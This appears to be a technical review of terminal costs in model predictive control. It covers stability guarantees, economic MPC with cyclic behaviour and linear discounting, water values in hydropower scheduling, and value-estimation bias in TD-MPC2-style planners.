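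*Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) notes that even the relaxed inequality is sufficient but not necessary for stability. A system with several state variables can converge even if its optimal cost rises at some steps.

Schurig, Ohlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs*, use the theory to route goods through a network with limited storage and transport. They build a simple routing rule that respects these limits and use its cost to bound the cost of the best plan. In an example with five storage points, this bound guarantees stability for horizons of 12 or more. At a horizon of 16, α is 0.54, so the total cost is at most 1.85 times the optimum. In simulation, the 16-step planner's total cost was 56.5, compared with 112 for the simple rule.

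Schurig and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out terminal conditions. A terminal set usually shrinks the set of states from which the controller works, and a terminal cost makes it harder to estimate how far the result is from the optimum. They also warn that the guaranteed horizon depends heavily on the stage cost. This is also true of the doubling system, where a two-step planner with zero terminal cost is already optimal if the stage cost is x² alone, with no penalty on control effort.

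### Giving the end of the horizon more weight

*On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its planner simulates N + M steps and multiplies the stage costs of the last M steps by a weight λ. This is equivalent to planning N steps with the terminal cost λV_M, where V_M is the cost of the best M-step plan from the endpoint.

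Suppose V_M falls by a fraction α of the stage cost at each step near the target. If λ is at least 1/α, then λV_M falls by at least the full stage cost, which makes it a control Lyapunov function in that region. This removes the need to design a terminal cost or find a stabilising controller.

The first N steps must also end in the region where this works, and there is no terminal set to force them to. The region contains all states where V_M is at most β, and d is the lowest possible stage cost outside it. Perez and colleagues show that if the best plan ends outside the region after N steps, it has stayed outside the whole time. Each of its first N steps then costs at least d, and its endpoint costs more than λβ. If the best plan's total cost is less than Nd + λβ, it must therefore end inside the region. From every state where this holds, the controller is guaranteed to respect all limits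 and converge to the target.

Raising λ enlarges the set of states with this guarantee. In the limit, the set includes every state from which the system can reach, within N steps, the interior of the region, where V_M is strictly below β. But the performance guarantee weakens, because the total cost can be as much as λ times the optimum.

We can see the trade-off in the doubling system with actions limited to between −1 and 1, N = 1 and M = 3. Here α is 0.923, so the weight λ must be at least 1.083, and the region around the target extends to |x| = 0.667. The smallest allowed weight guarantees stability from every |x| up to 0.72, with a total cost at most 8.3% above the optimum. A weight of 100 extends the guarantee to |x| = 0.83, close to the limit of 0.833 for reaching the region in one step, but the total cost could be up to 100 times the optimum.

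The actual cost is much lower than the bound, at least near the target. With λ = 100 and no active limits, the planner brings the state almost to zero in one step, at a total cost about 18% above the optimum. The bound is so much higher because it must also cover systems where a heavy terminal cost does more harm.

Perez and colleagues tested their method on a linear system with two state variables, using N = 10 and M = 6. In this test α was 0.761, so the smallest weight was 1.31. The guaranteed set grew as they raised the weight to 10,000. Their planner has to optimise over all 16 steps, and someone has to calculate α, β and d beforehand, but that calculation can be limited to an arbitrarily small region around the target.

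### When the terminal cost is a learned approximation

A learned terminal cost will be slightly wrong almost everywhere, and whether the system still converges depends on how the error behaves near the target. In the doubling system, suppose a network has learned the right curve but put its lowest point at 0.1 instead of 0, so the terminal cost is 4.236(x − 0.1)². With a one-step planner, the system still converges quickly, but to x = 0.131 instead of 0, and it then incurs a cost of about 0.034 at every step.

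Chatzikiriakos and colleagues prove that this kind of result is typical when the error has a fixed upper limit. They train a network to approximate the optimal cost of a longer MPC problem, and then use it as the terminal cost of a one-step planner, which is much faster to run. If the network is off by at most ε in every state, a poor choice of action can cost the planner at most 2ε. The true optimal cost therefore changes at each step by at most

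−ℓ(x, u) + 2ε

It keeps falling as long as the stage cost is above 2ε. In the doubling system with ε = 0.01, this is guaranteed when |x| is above 0.14. Closer to the target, the error can outweigh the stage cost, and the state may stop or wander.

Engineers call this property *input-to-state stability*. The state ends up within some distance of the target, and that distance shrinks to zero as the error does. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues assume that the model is exact and that the planner keeps the system in the region where the error limit holds. *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control* (2025) gives a similar guarantee when both the value function and the policy are approximations, with exact convergence when the errors are zero.

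A learned terminal cost can give exact convergence if its error shrinks along with the stage cost near the target. In *Predictive Control with Learning-Based Terminal Costs Using Approximate Value Iteration*, Moreno-Mora, Beckenbach and Streif (2022) study functions learned by value iteration, which repeatedly replaces the estimate with the result of looking one step ahead. They express the fitting error at each update and the change made by the last update as fractions of the stage cost with no action. If the two fractions add up to less than 1 and the horizon is long enough, the state converges to the target.

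Without fitting errors, this condition accepts any p between 3 and about 5.4 in the doubling system. It allows lower values than the control Lyapunov condition, which requires at least 4.236, but it still excludes the values between 1 and 3 that also work.

Moreno-Mora and colleagues tested their method on a simulated spacecraft manoeuvre. The guarantee required a horizon of 127 steps when the fractions added up to 0.36 or less, and 210 steps when they added up to 0.97. In simulation, 40 steps were more than enough, and the path hardly changed whether the sum was 0.1, 0.66 or 0.92. With so many steps, the plan ends very close to the target, so errors in the terminal cost barely affect the first action.

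The learned function mattered much more at a horizon of 10. With it, the spacecraft reached its target within 100 steps, but with zero terminal cost the spacecraft was still far away. The planner with zero terminal cost would have needed a horizon of about 45 to do almost as well. This is good evidence that the learned function helps in practice, but the proof doesn't cover a horizon of 10.

Guarantees become stricter when the terminal cost keeps changing while the controller is running. Beckenbach and Streif (2021), in *A Performance Bound for Model Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, allow each update to have an error of at most a fraction δ of the stage cost. If R is the highest ratio between the cost-to-go of the initial controller and the stage cost, their proof requires

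δ < 1 + 2R − √(4R² + 4R)

The guaranteed performance improves as δ approaches zero. Since the cost-to-go includes the first stage cost, R is at least 1, and the limit on δ can never exceed 17%. In the doubling system R is at least 4.236, which lowers the limit to about 5%. In Beckenbach and Streif's spacecraft example, the initial fitting error was up to 31% of the stage cost, which is above the limit, although the errors in later updates stayed at about 3% or less. The controller still steered the spacecraft to its target.

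Discounting can cause instability even when the learned function is exactly right. The proofs above use undiscounted costs, but critics in reinforcement learning usually predict discounted ones. If we discount the doubling system by a factor γ per step, the correct p satisfies γp² + (1 − 5γ)p − 1 = 0, and the planner multiplies the state by 2/(1 + γp) at each step. When γ is below 1/3, this multiplier is above 1, so the optimal discounted policy lets the state grow forever, because later costs count too little to justify the effort of preventing them. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 0.386, almost the same as without discounting.

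Mittal, Gallieri and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Model Predictive Control*, extend the standard stability results to discounted costs and imperfect models. They train a network so that its output decreases along recorded trajectories, multiply that output by a factor of at least 1, and use the result as the terminal cost of a one-step planner. In simulations of a pendulum and a vehicle, the method was more stable than several reinforcement learning methods.

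In their proof, Mittal and colleagues assume that the network's output has been formally verified to decrease throughout the region where the planner relies on it. Existing methods can verify this for systems with few state variables, by checking a fine grid of states or by symbolic calculation. For large systems, the researchers call verification an open research problem. Testing randomly sampled states can show that the condition very probably holds, but they do not consider that enough for a stability proof. In their experiments, they used validation data instead of formal verification.

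## Why can a planner put off acting forever?

A planner can put off an action forever if every new plan schedules that action for later. Each plan may be optimal over its own horizon, but the planner carries out only the first step, which is to wait, and then makes the same plan again. The usual stability proofs rule this out only for systems whose stage cost is zero at a known target and nowhere else, and many systems have no such target.

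### Costs without a target

In *economic MPC*, the stage cost measures money, energy or something else the operator wants to save, rather than distance from a target. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2023) gives the example of a building's heating and ventilation. The controller should keep energy costs down, and the best way to do so depends on the weather, the number of people inside and the price of electricity, all of which change unpredictably. The system, its limits and its costs determine the best long-run behaviour, which may be a steady state, a repeating cycle or something more complicated.

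Such a system usually costs money forever, even under perfect control, so engineers compare policies by their average cost per step. To design a terminal cost or a terminal set, they must first work out the best long-run behaviour, and redo this whenever prices change. *Linearly discounted economic MPC without terminal conditions for periodic optimal operation* (Schwenkel, Hadorn and colleagues, 2022) reports that practitioners often leave both out and lengthen the horizon until the results are satisfactory. Theory supports this when the best long-run behaviour is a steady state, but when it is a cycle, there may be no horizon beyond which the planner reliably works.

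### A planner that always waits one more step

Schwenkel and colleagues explain the problem with an example from Müller and Grüne. The example is a system with three states, −1, 0 and 1, and four possible moves.

| Move | Cost |
|---|---|
| −1 to −1 (wait) | 1 |
| −1 to 0 (go) | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 |
| 1 to 0 | 1.5 |

The system starts at −1, the only state with a choice. Waiting there costs 1 per step. After going to 0, the system alternates between 0 and 1 at an average cost of 0.75 per step, so the best policy is to go immediately. A planner with a horizon of three and a terminal value of zero compares these plans.

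| Plan | Cost | Endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, go, 0 to 1 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 |
| Go, 0 to 1, 1 to 0 | 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 0 |
| Wait, wait, go | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Wait three times | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | −1 |

The first plan has the lowest total penalty, so the planner waits. The state is still −1, so the planner chooses the same plan again. It incurs a penalty of 1 per step forever, although each plan it chooses includes going at the second step.

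The first plan has a lower total cost only because it stops at state 1, just before it would incur a cost of 1.5. A longer odd horizon doesn't change this. Going now avoids one waiting step, which costs 1, but incurs the 1.5 cost one more time within the horizon than waiting first does. Its total cost is therefore 0.5 higher, whether the horizon is 3 or 1,001. At an even horizon, both plans incur the 1.5 cost equally often, so going now costs 1 less in total. A planner with a horizon of 2 therefore behaves perfectly, while one with a horizon of 1,001 never leaves. At a horizon of 1, the two moves tie.

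Systems that move continuously can fail in the same way. Schwenkel and colleagues simulated an oscillator with two state variables, whose best cycle takes six steps. From one starting point, the planner stayed where it was forever at horizons of 15, 21, 27 and so on. From nearby points, it got trapped in a different six-step cycle with a much higher cost.

### Terminal values that end the waiting

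We can find the correct terminal costs from a version of the Bellman equation for average costs. Let h(s) be the extra cost of starting in state s, compared with paying the best average of 0.75 at every step:

h(s) = min over moves of [ cost − 0.75 + h(s′) ]

Only differences between terminal values matter, so we can set h(0) = 0. The move from 0 to 1 then gives 0 = 0 − 0.75 + h(1), so h(1) = 0.75. The move from 1 to 0 gives the same answer, since 1.5 − 0.75 + 0 = 0.75. From −1, going gives 1 − 0.75 + 0 = 0.25. Waiting gives h(−1) + 0.25, which can't be the minimum because the minimum equals h(−1). Therefore h(−1) = 0.25.

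Adding these terminal costs changes the comparison as follows.

| Horizon | Go now | Best plan that waits first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.5 + 0 = 2.5 | 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 |

The planner now goes immediately. Going is better by 0.25 at every horizon, which is the cost of spending one step at 1 instead of 0.75. The terminal costs don't have to be exact. With h(0) = 0, any h(1) between 0.5 and 1 works at every horizon, as long as h(−1) is above zero.

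A planner can put off acting forever even when every plan must end on the best cycle. *Periodic optimal control of nonlinear constrained systems using economic model predictive control* (Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer, 2020) considers a planner that meets this requirement and adds the cost of one full lap as a terminal cost. A lap costs the same wherever it begins, so this terminal cost treats every point on the cycle as equally good. In a similar three-state example, the planner waits forever at a cost of 1 per step, although the average cost on the cycle is close to zero. The problem can persist at arbitrarily long horizons with an even number of steps.

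Müller and Grüne's remedy is to carry out as many steps as the cycle has before replanning. In the example, a planner with a horizon of three would then wait once, go to 0 and stay on the cycle. However, the designer has to know how long the best cycle is.

### Linear discounting

Schwenkel and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge. They multiply the stage costs by linearly decreasing weights, so that step k of a plan, counting from zero, has weight (H − k)/H. At a horizon of three, the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. Going now then costs 1 + 0 + 0.5 = 1.5, and waiting first costs 1 + 0.67 + 0 = 1.67, so the planner goes now.

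The weighted cost of a plan is the average of its unweighted costs after one step, two steps and so on up to the horizon. Going now has cost 1 after one step, 1 after two and 2.5 after three, an average of 1.5. Waiting first has costs of 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.67. If a plan has a low cost at one stopping point only because a large cost comes just afterwards, the average includes that large cost at the next stopping point. Over a long horizon, the stopping points cover all parts of a cycle about equally, whatever its length, so the designer doesn't need to know the cycle. In the three-state example, going now has the lower weighted cost at every horizon from two upwards, and the difference approaches 0.25, the same as with the correct terminal costs.

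The weights must not fall in time with the cycle. *On discount functions for economic model predictive control without terminal conditions* (Schwenkel, Briem and colleagues, 2024) shows that if the weights fall only at every second step, the planner can wait forever at any horizon above two. In the paper's example, the average includes only odd stopping points, and waiting does better at all of these except the first.

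An ordinary discount factor is less effective. At γ = 0.99, the three-state planner still waits forever at every odd horizon from 3 to 109. More generally, the weights γᵏ never add up to more than 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in this case. If reaching the best cycle has a high enough initial cost, the discounted savings can never offset it, however long the horizon. Linear weights add up to (H + 1)/2, which grows without limit.

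Schwenkel and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the average cost with linear discounting approaches the optimum as the horizon grows. In the oscillator simulation, linear discounting reached the optimum at every horizon of 15 or more. Müller and Grüne's method needed a horizon of only 11, but it usually had a higher cost on the way to the cycle because it still took the unhelpful first steps.

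Linear discounting can also converge very slowly. In a simple model of economic growth, where the best behaviour is a steady state, the undiscounted planner needed a horizon of 11 to bring its average cost within 10⁻¹⁰ of the optimum. With linear discounting, it needed about 60,000. The 2024 paper reduces this to 17 by keeping full weight on the first half of the horizon and lowering the weights only in the second half. Its numerical examples suggest that this method works well when the best behaviour is a cycle, but they show no benefit from discounting when it is a steady state.

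### Plans that use up the stock

Even when there is a steady state, a terminal value of zero can distort the end of a plan. Over a long horizon, the optimal plan often moves to the best steady state, stays near it for most of the time, and leaves shortly before the end. Economists have called this the *turnpike property* since the 1950s, because on a long enough trip it is worth a detour to use the fast road. In *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, Faulwasser and Grüne (2020) define it as an upper limit on the time a plan spends more than any chosen distance from the steady state, where the limit doesn't depend on the horizon or the starting state.

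The last part of such a plan is the *leaving arc*. Faulwasser and Grüne illustrate it with a fishery, where x is the stock of fish and u is the fishing rate, which can be at most 5. The stock changes at the rate x(5 − x − u), and the cost per unit of time is

x + 2u − 2xu

The last term is the income from the catch. The best steady state is a stock of 2.75 with a fishing rate of 2.25, which earns a profit of 5.125 per unit of time.

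If leftover fish have no value, the plan keeps the stock at 2.75 until 0.23 time units before the end, then fishes at the maximum rate, which reduces the stock to 1.68. This earns 0.93 more than staying at the steady state would, because the total leaves out the later profit lost by reducing the stock.

A planner that replans continuously with a longer horizon never carries out this last part, because the end of the plan keeps moving into the future. But if the horizon is shorter than 0.23, even the first action belongs to the leaving arc. With a horizon of 0.1, the planner lets the stock fall to about 1.63 and keeps it there, earning 2.6 per unit of time, about half of what is possible. In many other systems, the plan only comes close to the steady state, so the leaving arc slightly changes the first action even at longer horizons. This influence usually fades exponentially as the horizon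 grows.

### The slope is a price

We can remove the leaving arc by valuing leftover fish correctly. At the best steady state, raising the fishing rate slightly increases profit by 2x − 2 = 3.5 times the change in rate and removes x = 2.75 times that change in fish, so each extra unit of fish caught brings in 3.5/2.75 ≈ 1.27. A small change in the catch can't improve the long-run result at this steady state, so a unit left in the water must also be worth about 1.27.

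The terminal value is then 1.27x, or −1.27x as a terminal cost. Its slope, 1.27, is the value of each unit of fish left at the end. Fishing at the maximum rate at the end still earns an extra 0.93, but it leaves 1.07 fewer units of fish, which are now worth 1.36. The plan therefore keeps the stock at 2.75 until the end.

Setting the value of leftover stock too high has the opposite effect. In another version of the fishery, with a different running cost, Faulwasser and Grüne use a terminal value of x²/2. At the best steady stock of 3.64, this makes one more unit worth 3.64, when the correct value is 1. The optimal plans then leave the steady state to build up stock before the end.

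A linear terminal cost for a system with several state variables has a separate slope for each variable. Faulwasser and Zanon (2020), in *Primal or Dual Terminal Constraints in Economic MPC?*, get these slopes by solving for the steady state with the lowest cost. The solution includes a Lagrange multiplier for each state variable, which measures how a small change in that variable would affect the cost. They use these multipliers as the slopes and compare the resulting terminal cost with two alternatives on a simulated chemical reactor whose best steady state has two concentrations of 0.5.

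| End of the plan | Horizon needed | Remaining distance from the steady state |
|---|---|---|
| Must reach the steady state | 7 | 0 |
| Zero terminal cost | 1 or more | below 0.076 e^(−0.29H) |
| Linear terminal cost | 1 | 0 |

With a zero terminal cost, the bound on the remaining distance is 0.057 at a horizon of one and halves with about every 2.4 steps added to the horizon. With the linear term, the distance is zero even at a horizon of one. This holds for this reactor, but the general theorem guarantees convergence only when the horizon is long enough. The prices are also exact only at the steady state, and when a stock is scarce, one more unit may be worth much more than its price.

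### What stored water is worth

Operators of hydroelectric dams face this problem daily, because water released today can't generate electricity at a better price next week. They call the price of stored water its *water value*. *Two-Stage Dual Dynamic Programming with Application to Nonlinear Hydro Scheduling* (2019) applies such a price to a simulated system of two reservoirs. At full release, the upper reservoir empties into the lower one in 156 hours, and the lower one empties in 283 hours.

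A planner that looks one day ahead can therefore use at most 15% of a full upper reservoir and 8% of a full lower one. If it placed no value on the remaining water, it could empty the upper reservoir in less than a week without inflow. The 2019 paper instead values leftover water at the energy it contains multiplied by the average electricity price over the planning period, using Swiss market prices from January 2017. The value of water in the upper reservoir also includes the energy it can generate later from the lower one. With this terminal value, releasing water pays roughly when the current price is above average. The rule works well only if later prices are similar to that average. Before a cold spell that raises prices, it would undervalue the water.

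A wrong water value can also affect trading. According to *Large-scale hydropower models in StochasticPrograms.jl* (2021), a producer with a high water value may find it best to generate nothing and buy the electricity it has promised to deliver. With a low value, it may generate more than it promised and sell the excess.

In *A Carryover Storage Valuation Framework for Medium-Term Cascaded Hydropower Planning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) blame incidents at two American dams on wrong estimates of the value of stored water. They attribute the first, at Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona in the 1980s, to an overestimate. Operators kept so much water in storage that an unexpectedly large inflow forced them to spill the excess, which severely eroded the spillway. They attribute the second, at Shasta Dam in California in 2021, to an underestimate. Operators released too much water, and the low reservoir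 reduced power supplies later that year. The surprise inflow also contributed to the Glen Canyon incident, so it can't be attributed to a wrong water value alone.

A single price per unit of water does not account for how full the reservoir is. Extra water is worth little when the reservoir is nearly full, because it may spill before anyone can use it, and worth more when operators expect a dry season. For two reservoirs run by Portland General Electric in Oregon, Chen and colleagues divide the possible storage levels into regions and calculate separate water values for each region, using forecasts of future inflow. To make this practical, they combine all future releases from a reservoir into one continuous period, which they say causes a discrepancy of about 2%.

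Operators can also set a target for how much water is left at the end of the day. *DRL-Based Medium-Term Planning of Renewable-Integrated Self-Scheduling Cascaded Hydropower* (2025) describes such targets as hard limits and water values as softer guidance. Unlike a target, which keeps the same amount of water whatever the day's prices, a water value lets the planner release more when electricity is expensive.

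Another approach for energy storage is to plan far enough ahead that the end of the horizon no longer affects the current decision. *How long is long enough?* (2024) gives a test for whether a horizon is long enough and a limit on the possible loss if it isn't. According to the paper, operators usually choose the horizon arbitrarily.

A planner can also calculate its own terminal values. *Optimal Hour-Ahead Bidding in the Real-Time Electricity Market with Battery Storage* (2014) first solves the problem with a terminal value of zero, which gives a value for each level of charge at the start of the period. It then solves the problem again with these as the terminal values, and repeats this until the policy stops changing. In an informal test, the battery no longer had to be empty at the end.

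Each repetition is equivalent to adding another full period to the horizon. This suits a battery market with a daily cycle, because the plan always ends at the same time of day if each period is a whole number of days. In the three-state example, repeating the calculation with a horizon of three would give effective horizons of 3, 6, 9 and so on. The policy would alternate between waiting and going, so the calculation would never settle.

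## How are terminal values learned, and what biases do they pick up?

A dam operator can calculate the value of water in two reservoirs, but a robot with dozens of joints has too many states for that. Engineers instead train a neural network to estimate these values from the robot's experience, usually with temporal-difference learning. The network's errors depend heavily on which policy collected the experience and on how the training code handles the end of each run.

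### Temporal-difference learning

Suppose the network values the current state at 40. The robot takes one step, receives a reward of 2, and arrives in a state that the network values at 50. With γ = 0.99, the reward and the new estimate together give a target for the old estimate:

2 + 0.99 × 50 = 51.5

Training moves the old estimate part of the way towards this target. At a learning rate of 0.1, it becomes

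40 + 0.1 × (51.5 − 40) = 41.15

Using an estimate in the target is called *bootstrapping*. It lets the network learn after every step, without waiting for the run to end. But any error in the later estimate passes into the earlier one. If the new state is actually worth 40, the target should have been 41.6, and the estimate should have risen by 0.16 instead of 1.15.

Normally the robot corrects such errors. It continues from the overvalued state and receives less reward than the network predicted, so the next update lowers the estimate. This works only for states and actions that the robot tries.

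In robotics, the critic usually rates a state together with an action. Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and following a policy π afterwards, and its target is

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The reward r and the next state s′ come from a recorded step, in which any policy may have chosen the action. The next action, π(s′), comes from the policy whose value the critic is learning. A critic can therefore learn the value of one policy from data that another policy collected, but the target may then depend on an action that isn't in the data.

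### The TD-MPC2 loop

*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) combined this kind of learning with a short-horizon planner. It learns a critic, a policy network that proposes actions, and a model that predicts rewards and next states. It performed well on 104 simulated control tasks with the same training settings, and much of the later research on learned terminal values builds on it.

*Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) lists the standard settings. At every step, the planner draws 512 three-step action sequences, 24 of them from the policy network. The model simulates each sequence, and the critic scores the endpoint as Q(s_H, π(s_H)), the value of letting the policy network take over from there. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences, draws new ones near them, and repeats this at least six times. It then takes one action and stores the result in a buffer that holds up to a million steps.

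Training draws random batches from this buffer. The critic learns from the target above, with the policy network supplying the next action. The policy network learns to choose the actions that the critic rates highest. The critic therefore learns the value of following the policy network, even though the planner chooses almost all of the robot's actions.

### Actions that the data do not cover

Suppose in some state the policy network picks an action that the critic values at 60, but whose true value is 40. When the robot reaches this state, the planner simulates three steps, finds that the action leads to poor rewards, and chooses a better one. The buffer records only the better action, so it has no data to correct the critic's estimate of 60.

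The critic keeps using the 60 in its targets for every state that leads there, which makes those targets 19.8 too high. The planner also uses it whenever a plan ends in that state, because it simulates nothing beyond that point. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy network would have taken the bad action itself, and the disappointing result would have lowered the estimate.

*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a graph of six states, two of which end the run. The planner has access to every reward and plans one step ahead, but the critic overvalues the worse of the two end states. When the planner starts on the left side of the graph, it still reaches the better end state, which gives a reward of 10. It never visits the worse one, so the critic's error remains. When the planner later starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse end state.

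Suppose the worse end state is worth 2, the critic values it at 12, and reaching it from the left carries a penalty of 5. From the left, the planner compares 12 − 5 = 7 with 10 for the better end state and chooses correctly. From the right there is no penalty, so it compares 12 with 10 and chooses the worse one. A policy that ignored the penalty and headed for the highest estimated value would have gone to the worse end state on its first run, received 2, and corrected the estimate.

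In the graph, the planner's success on the left only delays the correction, but in a large problem, the planner may never visit the regions that the policy network prefers. Lin and colleagues argue that the error then reinforces itself, because the policy network learns to prefer whatever the critic overvalues and so moves further from the planner's behaviour and the data. *Scaling World-Model Reinforcement Learning Through Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) also identifies a mismatch between TD-MPC2's search and its value learning.

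### How large the errors are

Lin and colleagues measured the error by letting the policy network control the robot for 100 episodes and comparing its average discounted reward with the critic's prediction at the start. They averaged the results over three training runs.

| Task | Numbers in each action | Critic's overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand (one-legged robot) | 4 | 15% |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% |
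| Humanoid walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
| Humanoid running | 61 | 2,159% |

The error grows with the number of joints and motors the robot has to control, because there are more ways for the policy network's action to differ from anything in the buffer. In the hard tasks, the error also persisted as training went on. On the running task with a one-step horizon, it grew almost linearly over two million steps. With the usual three-step horizon, it grew faster at first and then slowed.

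The largest percentages need careful interpretation because they compare the critic's predictions with the score of the policy network, which may be very poor at the task. When Spieler and Behnke tested TD-MPC2 on the humanoid running task, the planner scored 136 on average and the policy network alone scored 8. A critic that predicted the planner's score exactly would therefore have overestimated the policy network's score by 1,600%. This comparison is rough because the scores are undiscounted and come from separate training runs, but it means that an error of 2,159% does not show that the critic predicted twenty times more than the planner could achieve.

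Lin and colleagues also measured the error at the start of an episode, where they expected errors from all later states to have accumulated. But the planner scores endpoints throughout the episode, and only differences between competing endpoints affect its choice. The measurements show that the critic had not learned the policy's value, but not how often its errors changed an action.

### Keeping the policy close to the planner

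Lin and colleagues' remedy changes how the policy network learns. As well as a high rating from the critic, the network now gets credit for choosing actions that the planner was likely to choose in the same state. It maximises

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) + β log μ(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy network chooses action a, and μ(a|s) is the probability that the planner gave it when collecting the data. The middle term, which TD-MPC2 already had, keeps the policy's choices varied. The last term is new and penalises actions that the planner would hardly ever take. The critic's targets then use actions that the buffer covers better.

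The change takes fewer than ten lines of code. It greatly reduced the overestimate on all four tasks and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on a set of humanoid movement tasks. The average gain was slight on a set of easier tasks with dogs and smaller humanoids.

On two tasks, Lin and colleagues also removed the critic's rating from the policy's training, so that the policy only imitated the planner's past actions. This version did almost as well. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from keeping the policy near the data, with little contribution from the critic's ratings.

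### An accurate value for a weaker policy

Even a perfect critic in this loop would evaluate the wrong policy. It would predict what the policy network can achieve from the endpoint, but the planner will still be in control when the robot gets there. In the household battery example, the planner wasted the charge because its terminal values were correct for a wasteful rule. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* that TD-MPC2 has this problem because its terminal value describes a weaker policy than the planner.

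During training, the policy network did about as well as the planner in a simple running task. In harder running tasks with a dog and a humanoid, the policy network barely improved while the planner reached high scores. In these harder tasks, the gap between the estimated value of the planner's plans and that of the policy's own proposals also kept growing, so the planner increasingly had to make up for the policy.

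Bootstrapped MPC (BMPC) trains the policy network only to imitate the planner. The planner then uses the improved policy to propose actions, which gives the policy a better example to imitate. To train the critic, BMPC starts from a recorded state, lets the current policy choose an action, and uses the learned model to predict the reward and next state instead of taking them from the buffer. The target then reflects what the current policy would do, but it is only as good as the model.

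Planner actions in the buffer go out of date as the planner improves, and replanning every recorded state would be far too slow. At every tenth update, BMPC replans 20 states (0.8% of the states it trains on) and puts the new results back in the buffer.

On seven difficult tasks, BMPC needed 90,000 steps on average to reach a score of 795, compared with 360,000 for TD-MPC2. To test where the gain came from, Wang and colleagues trained an additional policy by imitation. Performance did not improve when they used this policy only to propose plans and the critic kept learning the old policy's value, but it did improve when the critic learned the imitating policy's value. This is the clearest evidence that the terminal value, rather than the search for good plans, limited TD-MPC2's performance, although the test covered only two tasks.

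In Spieler and Behnke's results, training the policy network to imitate the planner nearly closed the average gap between their scores on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. TD-MPC2 averaged 657 with its planner and 367 with the policy network alone, while BMPC, which uses imitation, averaged 711 and 706. A large gap remained on the larger humanoid, where BMPC scored 442 with its planner and 250 without it on slopes, and 403 and 208 on stairs.

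Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026), in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, report scores for both remedies.

| Task | TD-MPC2 | BMPC | TD-M(PC)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog trotting | 394 | 953 | 899 |
| Humanoid walking | 891 | 651 | 922 |
| Humanoid running | 196 | 358 | 852 |
| Humanoid on slopes | 210 | 498 | 902 |
| Humanoid over hurdles | 86 | 165 | 199 |
| Humanoid on an unstable board | 102 | 104 | 98 |

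Both remedies help a great deal on the dog task and on slopes but not on the unstable board, so the mismatch can't be the only obstacle there. Boyalakuntla and colleagues' own method, PL-MPC, adds further changes, including a penalty on endpoints where several critics disagree. Training the policy to resemble the planner has become common among TD-MPC2's successors, according to *EfficientTDMPC* (2026).

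### Why another measurement found underestimates

Spieler and Behnke repeated Lin and colleagues' measurement on a task where a simulated dog has to run. TD-MPC2 overestimated values early in training, though by less than Lin and colleagues had found, and underestimated them by the end. BMPC's errors were smaller throughout.

When BMPC's strong policy controlled the dog, BMPC's critic slightly overestimated the rewards the dog earned. TD-MPC2's critic underestimated them, though it was fairly accurate in episodes with low rewards. The critic from a version of TD-MPC2 trained without a planner underestimated them the most and gave almost the same value to every episode.

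That last critic had looked accurate when Spieler and Behnke compared its predictions with the results of its own policy, because the policy was poor and the critic correctly predicted poor results. It had never been trained on the outcomes of good running, so it had no basis for estimating their value. It would be of little use as a terminal value function in this range of behaviour, because it would barely distinguish one endpoint from another.

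Part of the disagreement with Lin and colleagues comes from what the critic's prediction is compared with. Suppose that from some state the policy network would earn 100, the planner would earn 350, and the critic predicts 300. The critic then overestimates the policy's value by 200% and underestimates the planner's by 14%. Lin and colleagues compared the critic with the policy's value, while Spieler and Behnke's test with BMPC's policy is closer to a comparison with the planner's.

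This can't explain why TD-MPC2's error changed sign during training, since Spieler and Behnke followed Lin and colleagues' method there. The tasks differed, and a critic can err in either direction on actions it has no data about. To guard against overestimation, TD-MPC2 also trains five critics and computes each target from the lower prediction of two chosen at random. This lowers its estimates, which might outweigh the overestimate once the policy stops changing quickly, but nobody has tested that explanation. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the cause may be more complicated than systematic overestimation. Both groups agree that the critic becomes more reliable when the policy network stays close to the planner.

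### Learning from the planner's own results

Engineers who already have a good model can learn terminal values without a policy network. Jordana and colleagues used value iteration to train the terminal cost that guided a point around an obstacle. They sampled thousands of states, solved a short planning problem from each one with the current network as terminal cost, and trained the network to predict the resulting total cost. Then they repeated the process with the new network. Each target is the cost of the planner's best plan, so it doesn't depend on a weaker policy.

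They tested the network on a simulated robot arm with seven joints. A second network, trained directly on near-exact costs from long-horizon planning, controlled the arm only slightly better, so they concluded that the remaining error came mostly from the network's limited size.

The training data can still bias such a function. Jordana and colleagues trained a terminal cost for a real robot arm that had to reach around a rod. Most randomly sampled tasks were easy because the arm didn't have to go around anything, so they discarded many of these to help the network learn the hard ones. With the learned cost, the arm went over the rod. Without it, the arm tried to go underneath and got stuck. When they turned the rod to angles outside the training range, the arm sometimes got stuck even with the learned cost, though the planner's collision limits still kept it safe.

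The planner can also get stuck on a poor plan during training, and the network then learns that plan's cost as if the plan were the best available.

### When a clock ends the episode

Most training consists of episodes with a fixed maximum length, after which the robot starts again from a new position. This gives more varied experience than one long run. When the task itself ends, for example because the robot falls, no future reward remains, so the correct target is the last reward alone. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that training code often treats reaching the time limit in the same way, and so sets the remaining value to zero even though the robot could have continued.

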